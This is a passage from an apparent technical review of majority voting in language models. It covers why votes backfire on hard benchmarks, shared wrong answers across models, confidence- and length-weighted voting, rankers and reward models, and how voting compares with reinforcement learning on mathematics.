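Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. If a model gives the correct answer 15% of the time and a wrong answer wins the vote, accuracy on that question falls 15 points, to zero. If the correct answer wins with 40% of the samples, accuracy rises 60 points, to 100%. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while a few questions gained 66 to 70.

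The backfire rates are less alarming than they sound, because they are high mainly as a result of both models failing on most of GPQA Diamond. They would be much lower on an easier test. A question counts as a backfire if the vote was wrong but at least one sample was right, so a question with one correct sample out of 64 counts the same as one with thirty. Llama's vote was wrong on 136 questions, and 130 of those were backfires, which is 65.7% of all the questions in the benchmark.

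Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses and fixed the predictions before analysing the other 151. On those 151, the backfire rates were 60.3% and 65.6%, well above the predicted minimum of 33%. Qwen's average accuracy on this harder subset was 31.8% with or without voting. Chemistry questions had the highest backfire rate for both models, but Bahuguna does not explain why.

### Attempts to predict when voting will hurt

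Someone who knew in advance exactly which questions voting would backfire on could use a single sample for those and vote on the rest. This would raise accuracy to 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. Bahuguna looked for a signal that could achieve some of this gain without using the correct answers.

One rule drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64, and none of 22 settings did meaningfully better. The rule used fewer samples, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

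This rule was unlikely to avoid backfires, because it votes in either case, and avoiding the loss would require falling back on a single sample. If six of eight samples agree on a wrong answer, a vote over 64 samples will usually return that answer too.

A better test of agreement is whether the winning answer is correct more often when its share of the votes is larger:

| Winner's share of the votes | Qwen: winner correct | Llama: winner correct |
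|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was a useful sign of a correct answer for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's accuracy was slightly lower in its highest-agreement group, but that group contains only 35 questions, so the drop could easily be chance. Bahuguna does not explain why high agreement failed to indicate correct answers for Llama.

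Another rule used token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the next token. If the average entropy of four samples was low, the rule returned their most common answer. Otherwise, it took a majority vote over 64 samples. This also made almost no difference. Bahuguna traces part of the problem to the averaging. Only one of the about 600 tokens in a chain of thought was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

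Bahuguna then measured the model's confidence in its answer as the gap in log-probability between the option letter it wrote and the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median gap corresponded to odds of more than 700 million to one. The reasoning has apparently settled the choice by the time the model writes the letter, so the model appears as certain in these samples as in those that agree with the most common answer.

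The gap carries some information across questions. It exceeded a high threshold in 82.0% of all correct samples and 76.2% of all incorrect ones. But the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question. A signal can therefore help identify questions the model probably gets right without helping to choose among its answers to one question. Bahuguna did not build a voting rule from this measure, and a more complex rule might still make use of it.

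Bahuguna states other limits of the study. It covers one benchmark and two small models, and Llama's single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is close to the 25% that guessing would give. The confidence measurements come from Qwen alone, because 29% of the responses were cut off in a planned repeat with a second model. Bahuguna also tried to include three reasoning models, but one was unavailable from the provider and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. Althoubi's experiment with Qwen3 fills some of that gap.

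### Very small models lose votes for a different reason

In very small models, a vote can go wrong because the answers scatter too much. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a vote over five samples for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. It tested each model at 16-bit precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, on 200 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500.

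Voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions, and a wrong one with a correct one on 4% to 12.5%. It raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. Voting spoiled 14 answers there and corrected 8, but a gap that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

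In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer had at most two of the five votes. The uncompressed Qwen gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, so two matching errors were often enough to win. Compression made the answers even more varied. By contrast, when a wrong answer won the vote with GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, it typically had most of the votes.

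A larger vote might recover some of the spoiled answers, since the correct answer may have been the most likely one and lost by chance. Yang and colleagues tested only five votes, so their data cannot show how many answers a larger vote would recover.

### What makes one wrong answer so common

A model could repeatedly give the same wrong answer because it favors certain option positions, it misreads the question, a wrong option looks plausible, or it learned something false in training. Researchers have tested some of these causes much more thoroughly than others.

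*Option position* is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can reorder the options and see whether the answer changes. Ding did this with 48 GPQA Diamond questions, drawing 50 samples for the original order and for each of two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, though these drops are uncertain with so few questions.

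Option position therefore explains only part of the agreement in these models, because wrong answers also coincide on AIME, which has no answer options. In newer models, many errors also persist when the options are reordered. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and a set of calculations over financial tables, each in an original version and three variants. When the variants changed only the order of the options, GPT 5.5 still gave a consistent wrong answer on 4.4% of questions and Claude on 5.3%. The two models' overall error rate in the study was 8.7%.

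*Misreading* is harder to isolate. When Zhang, Gondara and Novikova paraphrased the questions, the models still gave consistent wrong answers on 5.3% and 6.4% of them, so unlucky wording does not explain most of these errors. But a model could misunderstand every paraphrase in the same way. The study's closest test of this used variants that reverse a question's meaning, so that a different answer becomes correct. GPT 5.5 gave consistent wrong answers on 6.3% of these and Claude on 0.2%, which may mean that GPT 5.5 sometimes missed the reversal.

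*Tempting wrong options* are a plausible cause on GPQA Diamond, whose writers deliberately made the wrong options convincing. The stable preferences that Zhang, Tang and colleagues found fit this account, but their analysis does not show where those preferences come from. In the finance study, GPT 5.5 still made consistent errors on 3.5% of questions, and Claude on 5.5%, after the wrong options were reworded. The exact wording was therefore not responsible for these errors, but the content of the options may have been. A proper test of this would replace the tempting options with implausible ones or remove the options altogether.

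The evidence for *shared misconceptions* is only indirect. If false beliefs come from text that many developers train on, models from different companies should make the same mistakes. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate expected from how often each model picks each letter. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7.

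Models may also make the same mistake because a tempting option misleads them all, and some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Ding notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, including one on which all four models chose D although the key lists B. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. But this comparison treats all questions as equally hard, and hard questions alone would produce some overlap.

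Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The figures are compatible because Ding considered only questions that both models got wrong, while Llama, the larger model, may have known many of the answers that Qwen lacked. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from fine-tuning as possible causes, but they did not test either. A test would require changing what a model is trained on and checking whether its repeated errors change too.

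### What agreement is worth as evidence

On a single question, agreement among samples measures how strongly the model prefers an answer, not whether that preference is justified. The most common answer is still slightly more likely to be correct, on average, than a randomly sampled one, even on a test as hard as GPQA Diamond, where choosing it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.7 points.

Agreement is more informative when compared across questions. Ding found that agreement and correctness were positively correlated for every model and prompt tested, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was weakest for the full-size GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did but were no more accurate.

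The next table compares that model with the two in the finance study. High agreement means that at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, or that the finance models scored at least 0.8 on a measure of consistency across variants of a question. The accuracies at lower agreement follow from the published totals:

| | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
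| Answers with high agreement | 90% | 77% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 48% |
| Accuracy with high agreement | 94% | 52% |
| Accuracy with lower agreement | 66% | about 35% |

Answers with the same level of agreement are 94% accurate in one case and 52% accurate in the other, mainly because the models differ in overall accuracy. In both cases, high-agreement answers are only three or four percentage points more accurate than all answers together, since most answers have high agreement. This also explains why 60% of all errors in the finance study had high agreement, even though high-agreement answers were usually correct.

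Multiple-choice tests limit how well agreement can separate correct answers from wrong ones, because lucky and unlucky guesses look the same. Althoubi calculates this limit by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable answers on GPQA Diamond. With four options, this assumption implies that it knew about 18% of the answers and guessed the rest, so more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Even a perfect signal of what the model knows would then rank a correct answer above a wrong one only 73.5% of the time. Agreement did so 60.5% of the time, which is a better result against a maximum of 73.5% than against 100%.

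Low agreement is therefore more useful as a warning than high agreement is as reassurance. In the finance study, answers with low agreement were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. To turn a level of agreement into a probability of being correct, a developer has to measure how often the model's answers at that level are correct on similar questions with known answers.

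## Picking out a correct answer that lost the vote

When a wrong answer wins the vote, the correct one is often among the samples. The selection gap is the share of questions on which the model produced the correct answer at least once but the vote returned a different one. It equals the coverage of the samples minus the accuracy of the vote. A perfect selection method would close the gap, but it could not help on questions where every sample is wrong.

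### How wide the gap is

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, using from one to 10,000 samples per problem. They compared it with the accuracy of a majority vote and of two methods that use a reward model, a model trained to score answers. One method returned the answer with the highest score, and the other weighted each vote by its score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three methods levelled off somewhere between 100 and several hundred samples. Majority voting levels off because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples raises coverage without changing which answer is most common.

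Some of this coverage is luck. Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. It probably guessed many of the answers, since a lot of them are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. But GSM8K is easier than MATH, so this doesn't show how much of the coverage on MATH came from guessing.

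The gap is much smaller for recent reasoning models with a realistic number of samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 questions from five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. With 16 samples per question, the vote was correct 78.4% of the time and coverage was 87.7%, a gap of 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so even perfect selection would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

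### Weighting votes by the model's confidence

The cheapest way to improve on a plain vote is to give some chains of thought more weight than others, using information the model has already computed. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a method called DeepConf on the model's next-token probabilities. At each position, it takes the 20 most probable tokens and computes

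```
confidence = −(1/20) · Σ_j log P(j)
```

A larger value means the model is more certain. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very small probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large.

DeepConf then averages these values over stretches of text, typically 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole chain can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. A chain's score can be the lowest average among its stretches, the mean of the lowest tenth of those averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. For each answer, DeepConf adds up the scores of the chains that reach it. Before counting, it can also discard low-scoring chains, keeping the top 90% or the top 10%.

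Discarding chains can affect the vote far more than weighting them. In data plotted by Fu and colleagues, confidence scores for the last 2,048 tokens range from roughly 10 to 20, so one vote counts at most about twice as much as another. Suppose six chains reach a wrong answer with an average score of 12, and four reach the correct one with an average of 17. The wrong answer still wins the weighted vote, 72 to 68. If the four correct chains are also the four most confident, keeping only those four makes the correct answer win.

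With 512 chains per question on AIME 2025, DeepConf raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% with a plain vote to 99.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 87.4%. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the gains amount to about one question for GPT-OSS-120B and one and a half for the DeepSeek model. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repetitions, which removes most of the randomness from sampling but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

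DeepConf can also save computation. It generates 16 full chains to set a confidence threshold for each question, then abandons later chains as soon as they fall below it. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens with this method.

### Why 280 tests found no benefit

Althoubi's results in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* seem to contradict these gains. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes. Six each used one signal from a different family, such as token entropy, log-probability or chain length, and the seventh used a fitted combination of all six signals. Althoubi compared each method with a plain vote over eight samples, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14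 expected by chance.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than they look. Weighted and plain voting agreed on 98.5% of question-method pairs, which leaves 1,010 disagreements, or fewer than four per comparison. If a weighted vote won all four of its disagreements, chance alone would still produce that result one time in sixteen. To remain significant after correction for 280 tests, it would need about thirteen wins and no losses. Most of the comparisons therefore had little chance of reaching significance, which also explains why there were fewer low p-values than chance would suggest.

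The agreement rate is more informative. If two methods give different answers to only 1.5% of questions, their average accuracy can differ by at most 1.5 points. The weighted vote was right on 56.3% of those questions, which implies an average gain of about 0.2 points if the plain vote was right on the rest. Weighting eight samples by confidence may help slightly, but too little to matter for most purposes.

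The experimental settings explain most of the difference from DeepConf. Althoubi used eight samples rather than DeepConf's 512, and states that the test covers weighting but not filtering. Keeping the top 10% of eight chains would leave only one, so DeepConf's strongest option has no real equivalent with so few samples. The two results are compatible, and neither shows what filtering does with a moderate number of samples.

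How well confidence identifies correct chains also depends on the model and the benchmark. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a confidence score ranks a correct chain above an incorrect one from the same question, where guessing would give 50%. For GPT-OSS-120B, DeepConf's score for the end of the chain did so 70% of the time on AIME 2025, but only 57% of the time on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science questions. For Ministral3-14B, the figure was between 35% and 42% on all four benchmarks, so wrong chains tended to get higher confidence scores than correct ones. Fu and colleagues' best-known result is for a model and a benchmark on which the signal works well.

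Althoubi found a similar reversal within a single model. In the fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer tokens counted in an answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A developer who weights votes by confidence without checking whether high confidence should count for or against an answer on that model could make the vote worse.

Training a program on the confidence values might remove the need to choose a summary in advance. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network on only the sequence of confidence values in each chain. The values near the end of a chain were the most informative about whether its answer was correct, and weighting votes by the network's output beat both plain voting and fixed summaries such as DeepConf's. However,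 the network was trained on other questions with known answers from the same benchmarks. Althoubi's fitted combination also looked better than simple agreement on the benchmark used to fit it, but its average advantage disappeared on the other four.

### Weighting by length

Longer chains of thought are more often wrong, for several possible reasons. A model that is stuck may keep repeating itself, and a longer chain has more places for an error. Some reinforcement learning methods also divide the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, which makes long wrong answers cheaper during training. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, turned this pattern into a vote weight:

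```
weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−w₁·l − w₀))
```

Here l is the chain's length, measured in standard deviations above or below the average on the first question. The method starts with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1, so a chain one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73, and one that is one standard deviation longer gets 0.27. On each question, before weighting the votes, the method adjusts w₀ and w₁ by treating the answer that won the plain vote as correct. It therefore needs no answer key, but when the plain vote is wrong, it learns from a wrong answer.

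Average accuracy was higher than with plain voting in three sets of experiments, rising from 57.1% to 58.9% with 16 samples, from 71.8% to 73.7% with four, and from 56.7% to 62.4% with ten. The last gain is the largest and the least certain. Parascandolo and colleagues took the plain-voting scores for the experiments with 16 and ten samples from earlier papers instead of rerunning plain voting, so part of the improvement in those two sets may come from differences in the samples or in how a program extracted the answers.

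Keeping only the shortest chain did worse than voting. It scored 50.5% against 57.1% in the first set of experiments and 69.2% against 71.8% in the second. Voting among the three shortest chains scored 55.7% in the first set. Some long chains are correct, and discarding them also loses the benefit of having many votes.

The length of a chain of thought is a better guide to how hard the question is than to which answer to choose. Because models write more on difficult questions, length and accuracy can be strongly related across a benchmark even if short and long chains on any one question are equally reliable. In Althoubi's data, length separated correct from incorrect answers well on open-ended mathematics, but weighting votes by length brought no significant gain.

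### Checking whether a chain reaches the same answer again

Iwase and colleagues test each chain by cutting it after 75% of its tokens, having the model write a new ending, and checking whether the answer is the same. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, a contest for high-school students, correct answers reappeared 87.8% of the time and wrong ones 48.1% of the time. Correct answers reappeared more often for all five models on all four benchmarks, although in one case the rates were as close as 45.0% and 37.5%.

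An answer that both endings reach gets a full vote. If the endings differ, each answer gets a smaller one, such as an eighth. On a question with two possible answers, the pairs that differ give each answer the same amount and cancel out. Let p be the probability that a chain's first answer is correct, and let r_C and r_W be the probabilities that a correct and a wrong answer reappear. In a large vote, the correct answer then wins if

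```
p · r_C > (1 − p) · r_W,   or   p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)
```

With the rates from HMMT, the correct answer would need a probability of only about 35% to win, compared with 50% in a plain vote. A minority answer can therefore win, but those rates are averages over many questions. Iwase and colleagues found that correct answers reappear less often on harder questions, while the rate for wrong answers depends much less on difficulty. The advantage is therefore smaller on harder questions, where it is most needed, but it does not vanish.

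Generating the new endings uses extra tokens, so a fair comparison with plain voting is at equal token use. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the method reached practically the same accuracy as a very large plain vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. It can also exceed that accuracy. With Ministral3-14B on AIME 2025, plain voting stops improving at 57.6%, while one version of the new weights reached 61.6%. When single samples were already nearly as accurate as a large vote, the method helped little, and stopping the sampling early saved more tokens.

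### Rankers, reward models and judges

A ranker compares all the candidate answers to a question and learns from examples what the correct one tends to look like. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained one on five features:

- the length of the answer in characters
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
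- whether any step in its chains strays from the rest of the reasoning
- how many intermediate stages its chains have in common

They tested the ranker on 99 samples per question from Llama 3.1-8B. Compared with plain voting, it raised accuracy by 6.8% on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and by 8.0% on HotpotQA. These gains are relative, so an 8% gain would take a score of 50% to 54%. On PopQA, the ranker did better with 18 samples than voting did with 99. The relative gain on MATH-500 was 3.6%, and rankers trained on factual questions did much worse there than one trained on mathematics.

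Part of the ranker's advantage on factual questions may come from repairing split votes. Majority voting counts different forms of an author's name as separate answers, but the ranker favors them because they are close in meaning. Numerical answers to mathematics problems have no near-synonyms, so they would not benefit in this way. Marina and colleagues also report that the ranker still falls well short of perfect selection and often fails to pick a correct answer that is in the sample.

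A reward model scores each solution separately, without regard to how many others agree with it. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, compared a vote over six samples with the answer that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. The figures are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks and four sets of programming problems:

| Task and model | One sample | Vote over six | Highest reward of six |
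|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 68.9% | 63.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 60.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.4% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 80.4% | 81.0% | 82.2% |

The reward model did worse than the vote in mathematics and better on code. Votes are harder to count for code because correct programs rarely have the same text, whereas correct solutions to an equation end in the same number. Choosing the highest-scoring answer also has a weakness that grows with the number of samples, because the reward model may overrate any of the additional wrong answers.

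The mathematics comparison may come out differently for complete solutions, because many of the responses probably ended before the model had finished. Lin and colleagues limited the models to about 8,000 tokens of context, and Qwen3-8B scored only 23.3% on AIME 2025 with one sample. Fu and colleagues report 68% for the same model and contest.

Another language model can also read the candidates and choose one. Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-120b pick among the five most common answers from a much smaller reasoning model. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, the small model received its earlier answers to a question and solved it again several times. The majority answer was replaced only when all the new solutions agreed on one alternative. This happened 13 times, and the replacement was correct each time. Some of the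 13 cases involve the same question, so the evidence is promising but limited. A developer could also train a model to combine candidates into a new answer, which could in principle be correct even if every candidate is wrong.

### Counting the answers a method corrects and spoils

Any method that departs from the vote can do damage as well as good. Ma and Zhang call a changed answer an override, a change from wrong to right a rescue, and a change from right to wrong a regression. If a method makes R rescues and D regressions in N cases, then

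```
change in accuracy = (R − D) / N
```

Replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect on accuracy. A method that gains two points on 100 questions could have corrected two wrong answers and changed no right ones, or corrected twelve wrong answers and made ten right ones wrong. The second method is much riskier to use, but a table of accuracies would not show the difference.

Ma and Zhang started from the 16-sample votes and obtained eight more answers in one of several ways. They changed the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the figures for helpers are averages over three pairs of models:

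| Source of the eight new answers | At least 5 agree | At least 6 | At least 7 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs that the same model wrote | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| A more accurate helper model | +8.59 | +5.04 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| A less accurate helper model | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

Eight more samples of reasoning from the same model rarely changed the answer, because they came from the same answer distribution as the first 16. With a threshold of five matching answers, the new samples confirmed the wrong answer in 31% of the cases where the vote was wrong and overrode it in only 4.5%. In another 60%, they were too scattered for any answer to reach the threshold.

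Rewording a problem may help more than asking it again. In Lin and colleagues' method, if the model's first two answers disagree and its next two also disagree, it rewords the problem and solves the new version. Qwen3-8B averaged 75.8% in mathematics with this method, compared with 68.9% with a vote. The token limit makes this result hard to interpret too, because rewording may have helped simply by leading to a solution short enough to finish.

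When at least five programs had to agree, they overrode 20% of the wrong votes. Per 100 cases, they made 2.81 rescues (wrong answers corrected) and 0.67 regressions (correct answers made wrong). Requiring a sixth program to agree removed every regression and lost few rescues. This is weak evidence that the method is safe, because the programs changed very few answers, only eight when all of them had to agree. Zero failures in eight is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%. Requiring more agreement also can never add regressions, because it can only remove changes.

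A more accurate helper produced the largest gains, but the helper would have done as well alone. Overriding the smallest model's votes with Qwen3-30B's answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers scored 84.0%, so the smaller model's 16 samples didn't improve accuracy. Combining gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B scored 1.8 points higher than Qwen3-30B did with 16 samples of its own, but the confidence interval (−0.7 to +4.4) includes zero. Ma and Zhang conclude that a developer should try the stronger model by itself before combining it with a weaker one.

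### Why an outside check can close the gap

The model's own signals of correctness tend to fail together. A misconception that makes a wrong answer common can also make the model confident in that answer and make new endings to its reasoning reach it again. A check that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs can pick out a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples, even when a wrong one appears 900 times.

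Executing a program is a partial check of this kind. The model still decides how to set up the problem, but the computer does the calculation. Ma and Zhang tested whether execution matters by giving gpt-oss-20b the programs it had written and asking it to predict their output. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when they ran the programs, but the same rule never changed a vote when it used the model's predictions. The gain seems to come from executing the code and not just from writing it, though all the changes occurred on five questions. Execution cannot catch a misreading, because a program that solves the wrong problem also runs without an error.

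The quality of the check sets a limit on what more samples can achieve. Suppose a sample is correct with probability p, and the check accepts correct answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. If a developer returns a random accepted answer, the chance that it is correct is

```
p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)
```

When correct answers are rare, a check can pick them out reliably only if it accepts almost no wrong ones. For example, if 1% of samples are correct and the check accepts all of them and no wrong answers, 100% of the accepted answers are correct. If it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, that share falls to about 50%, and if it accepts 10% of them, to about 9%. Drawing more samples doesn't improve these figures, because correct and wrong answers still pass the check in the same proportions.

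Proof checkers come closest to reliably picking out a correct answer that lost the vote. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician can write a statement and its proof precisely enough for software to verify every step. A model can guess the number at the end of a word problem, but it has practically no chance of guessing a valid proof. Brown and colleagues had Llama models write Lean proofs for 130 competition problems. Because the checker could identify any valid proof among the samples, a rise in coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) was also a rise in solved problems. The guarantee applies only to the formal statement, so someone still has to check that it matches the original question.

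Software tests are a weaker check, but they cover far more everyday work. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, as judged by the projects' own tests. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. A developer gets this benefit only if the tests exist before the fix does, and tests can pass a program that contains a bug or reject a correct one. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, they found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct.

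## Voting compared with reinforcement learning in mathematics

Voting leaves a model's answer distribution as it is, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes correct answers more probable. One could argue that voting should achieve the same thing without training:

1. RLVR only raises the probability of correct answers that the model already samples.
2. A large vote returns the model's most probable answer.
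3. A large vote with the untrained model should therefore match the trained model.

The conclusion would follow if training only sharpened the answer distribution, that is, if it raised every answer's probability to the same power and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Sharpening makes the most probable answer more probable without changing which answer that is. A large vote would therefore return the same answer before and after training, and with enough sharpening, a single sample from the trained model would return it too.

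RLVR, however, favours correct answers over common ones. In a simplified version that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, the best distribution for a training question is

```
P_new(a) ∝ P_old(a) · exp(r(a) / β)
```

where r(a) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the earlier example in which a correct answer with 30% loses to a wrong one with 45%. If training doubles the weight of the correct answer before rescaling, it ends at 46% and the wrong one at 35%. The correct answer now wins a vote that it used to lose, although training only raised the probability of an answer the model already sampled. Both premises hold here, yet the conclusion is false.

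The model gets no reward on a new question, so the improvement has to carry over from the training questions, for instance because the model has become more likely to pick a suitable method. Experiments are needed to find out how often this changes the most probable answer.

### Evidence that training mostly reweights existing answers

If RLVR adds new abilities, a trained model should solve questions that the original model cannot solve in hundreds of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such questions by comparing pass@k before and after training. Its mathematics experiments mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a common form of RLVR that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average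 of its group.

The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once the number of samples, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues write that DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, had already reported a similar trend for one instruction-tuned model on two benchmarks.

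Other results support the same conclusion. The AIME 2024 questions that a trained model solved were nearly a subset of those its base model solved. For two of the questions, Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

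Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, examined which questions a model answers correctly more often after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They drew 256 samples per MATH-500 question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after RLVR. Of the questions the model originally got right in 65 to 128 samples, 83% rose above 128 correct samples. Of the 18 questions it originally got right in one to four samples, 11 stayed in that range and three fell to zero.

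The way GRPO learns can explain this pattern. If a question has a 1% success rate, all eight samples in a group will be wrong 92% of the time, and the group then provides no learning signal. Easier questions in the same batch still change the parameters, which can make the rare correct answer even rarer.

One of Kim and colleagues' experiments fits less well with the idea that training only changes probabilities. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy on new questions by 0.8 points. Fine-tuning it on the RLVR-trained model's solutions instead raised its accuracy by 11.6 points, about as much as RLVR had. They conclude that RLVR produced good solutions that were absent before. Those solutions could also have been rare in the original model, since the fine-tuning used at most eight of its correct solutions per question.

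### Lucky guesses and reliable answers

A high pass@k can come from guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* gives an extreme case, a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every problem correctly at least once.

The paper proposes a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its samples. Cover@0.2, for example, counts only questions with a success rate of 20% or more. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

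```
pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1−τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ
```

The weight shifts towards thresholds near zero as k grows. At k = 128, 72% of the weight lies on thresholds below 1%, so pass@128 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds and is a poor measure of reliability.

Training helps a great deal by the stricter measure. On five kinds of mathematics problem made harder than or different from the training problems, the untrained model reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of the problems and an 80% success rate on 1.1%. GRPO raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%, and the best of the other training methods reached 33.6% and 23.3%.

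Cover@0.5 is also a lower bound on the accuracy that majority voting approaches as the number of samples grows, because a correct answer with more than half of the probability always wins a large vote. The bound can fail only when there are exact ties.

A high threshold cannot settle whether training adds abilities, because it excludes the rare correct answers in dispute. Reading the solutions is more informative. Yue and colleagues checked the GSM8K questions that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 out of 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. So although guessing inflates pass@k, it does not explain why the base models overtake the trained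 ones as k increases.

### Questions gained and questions lost

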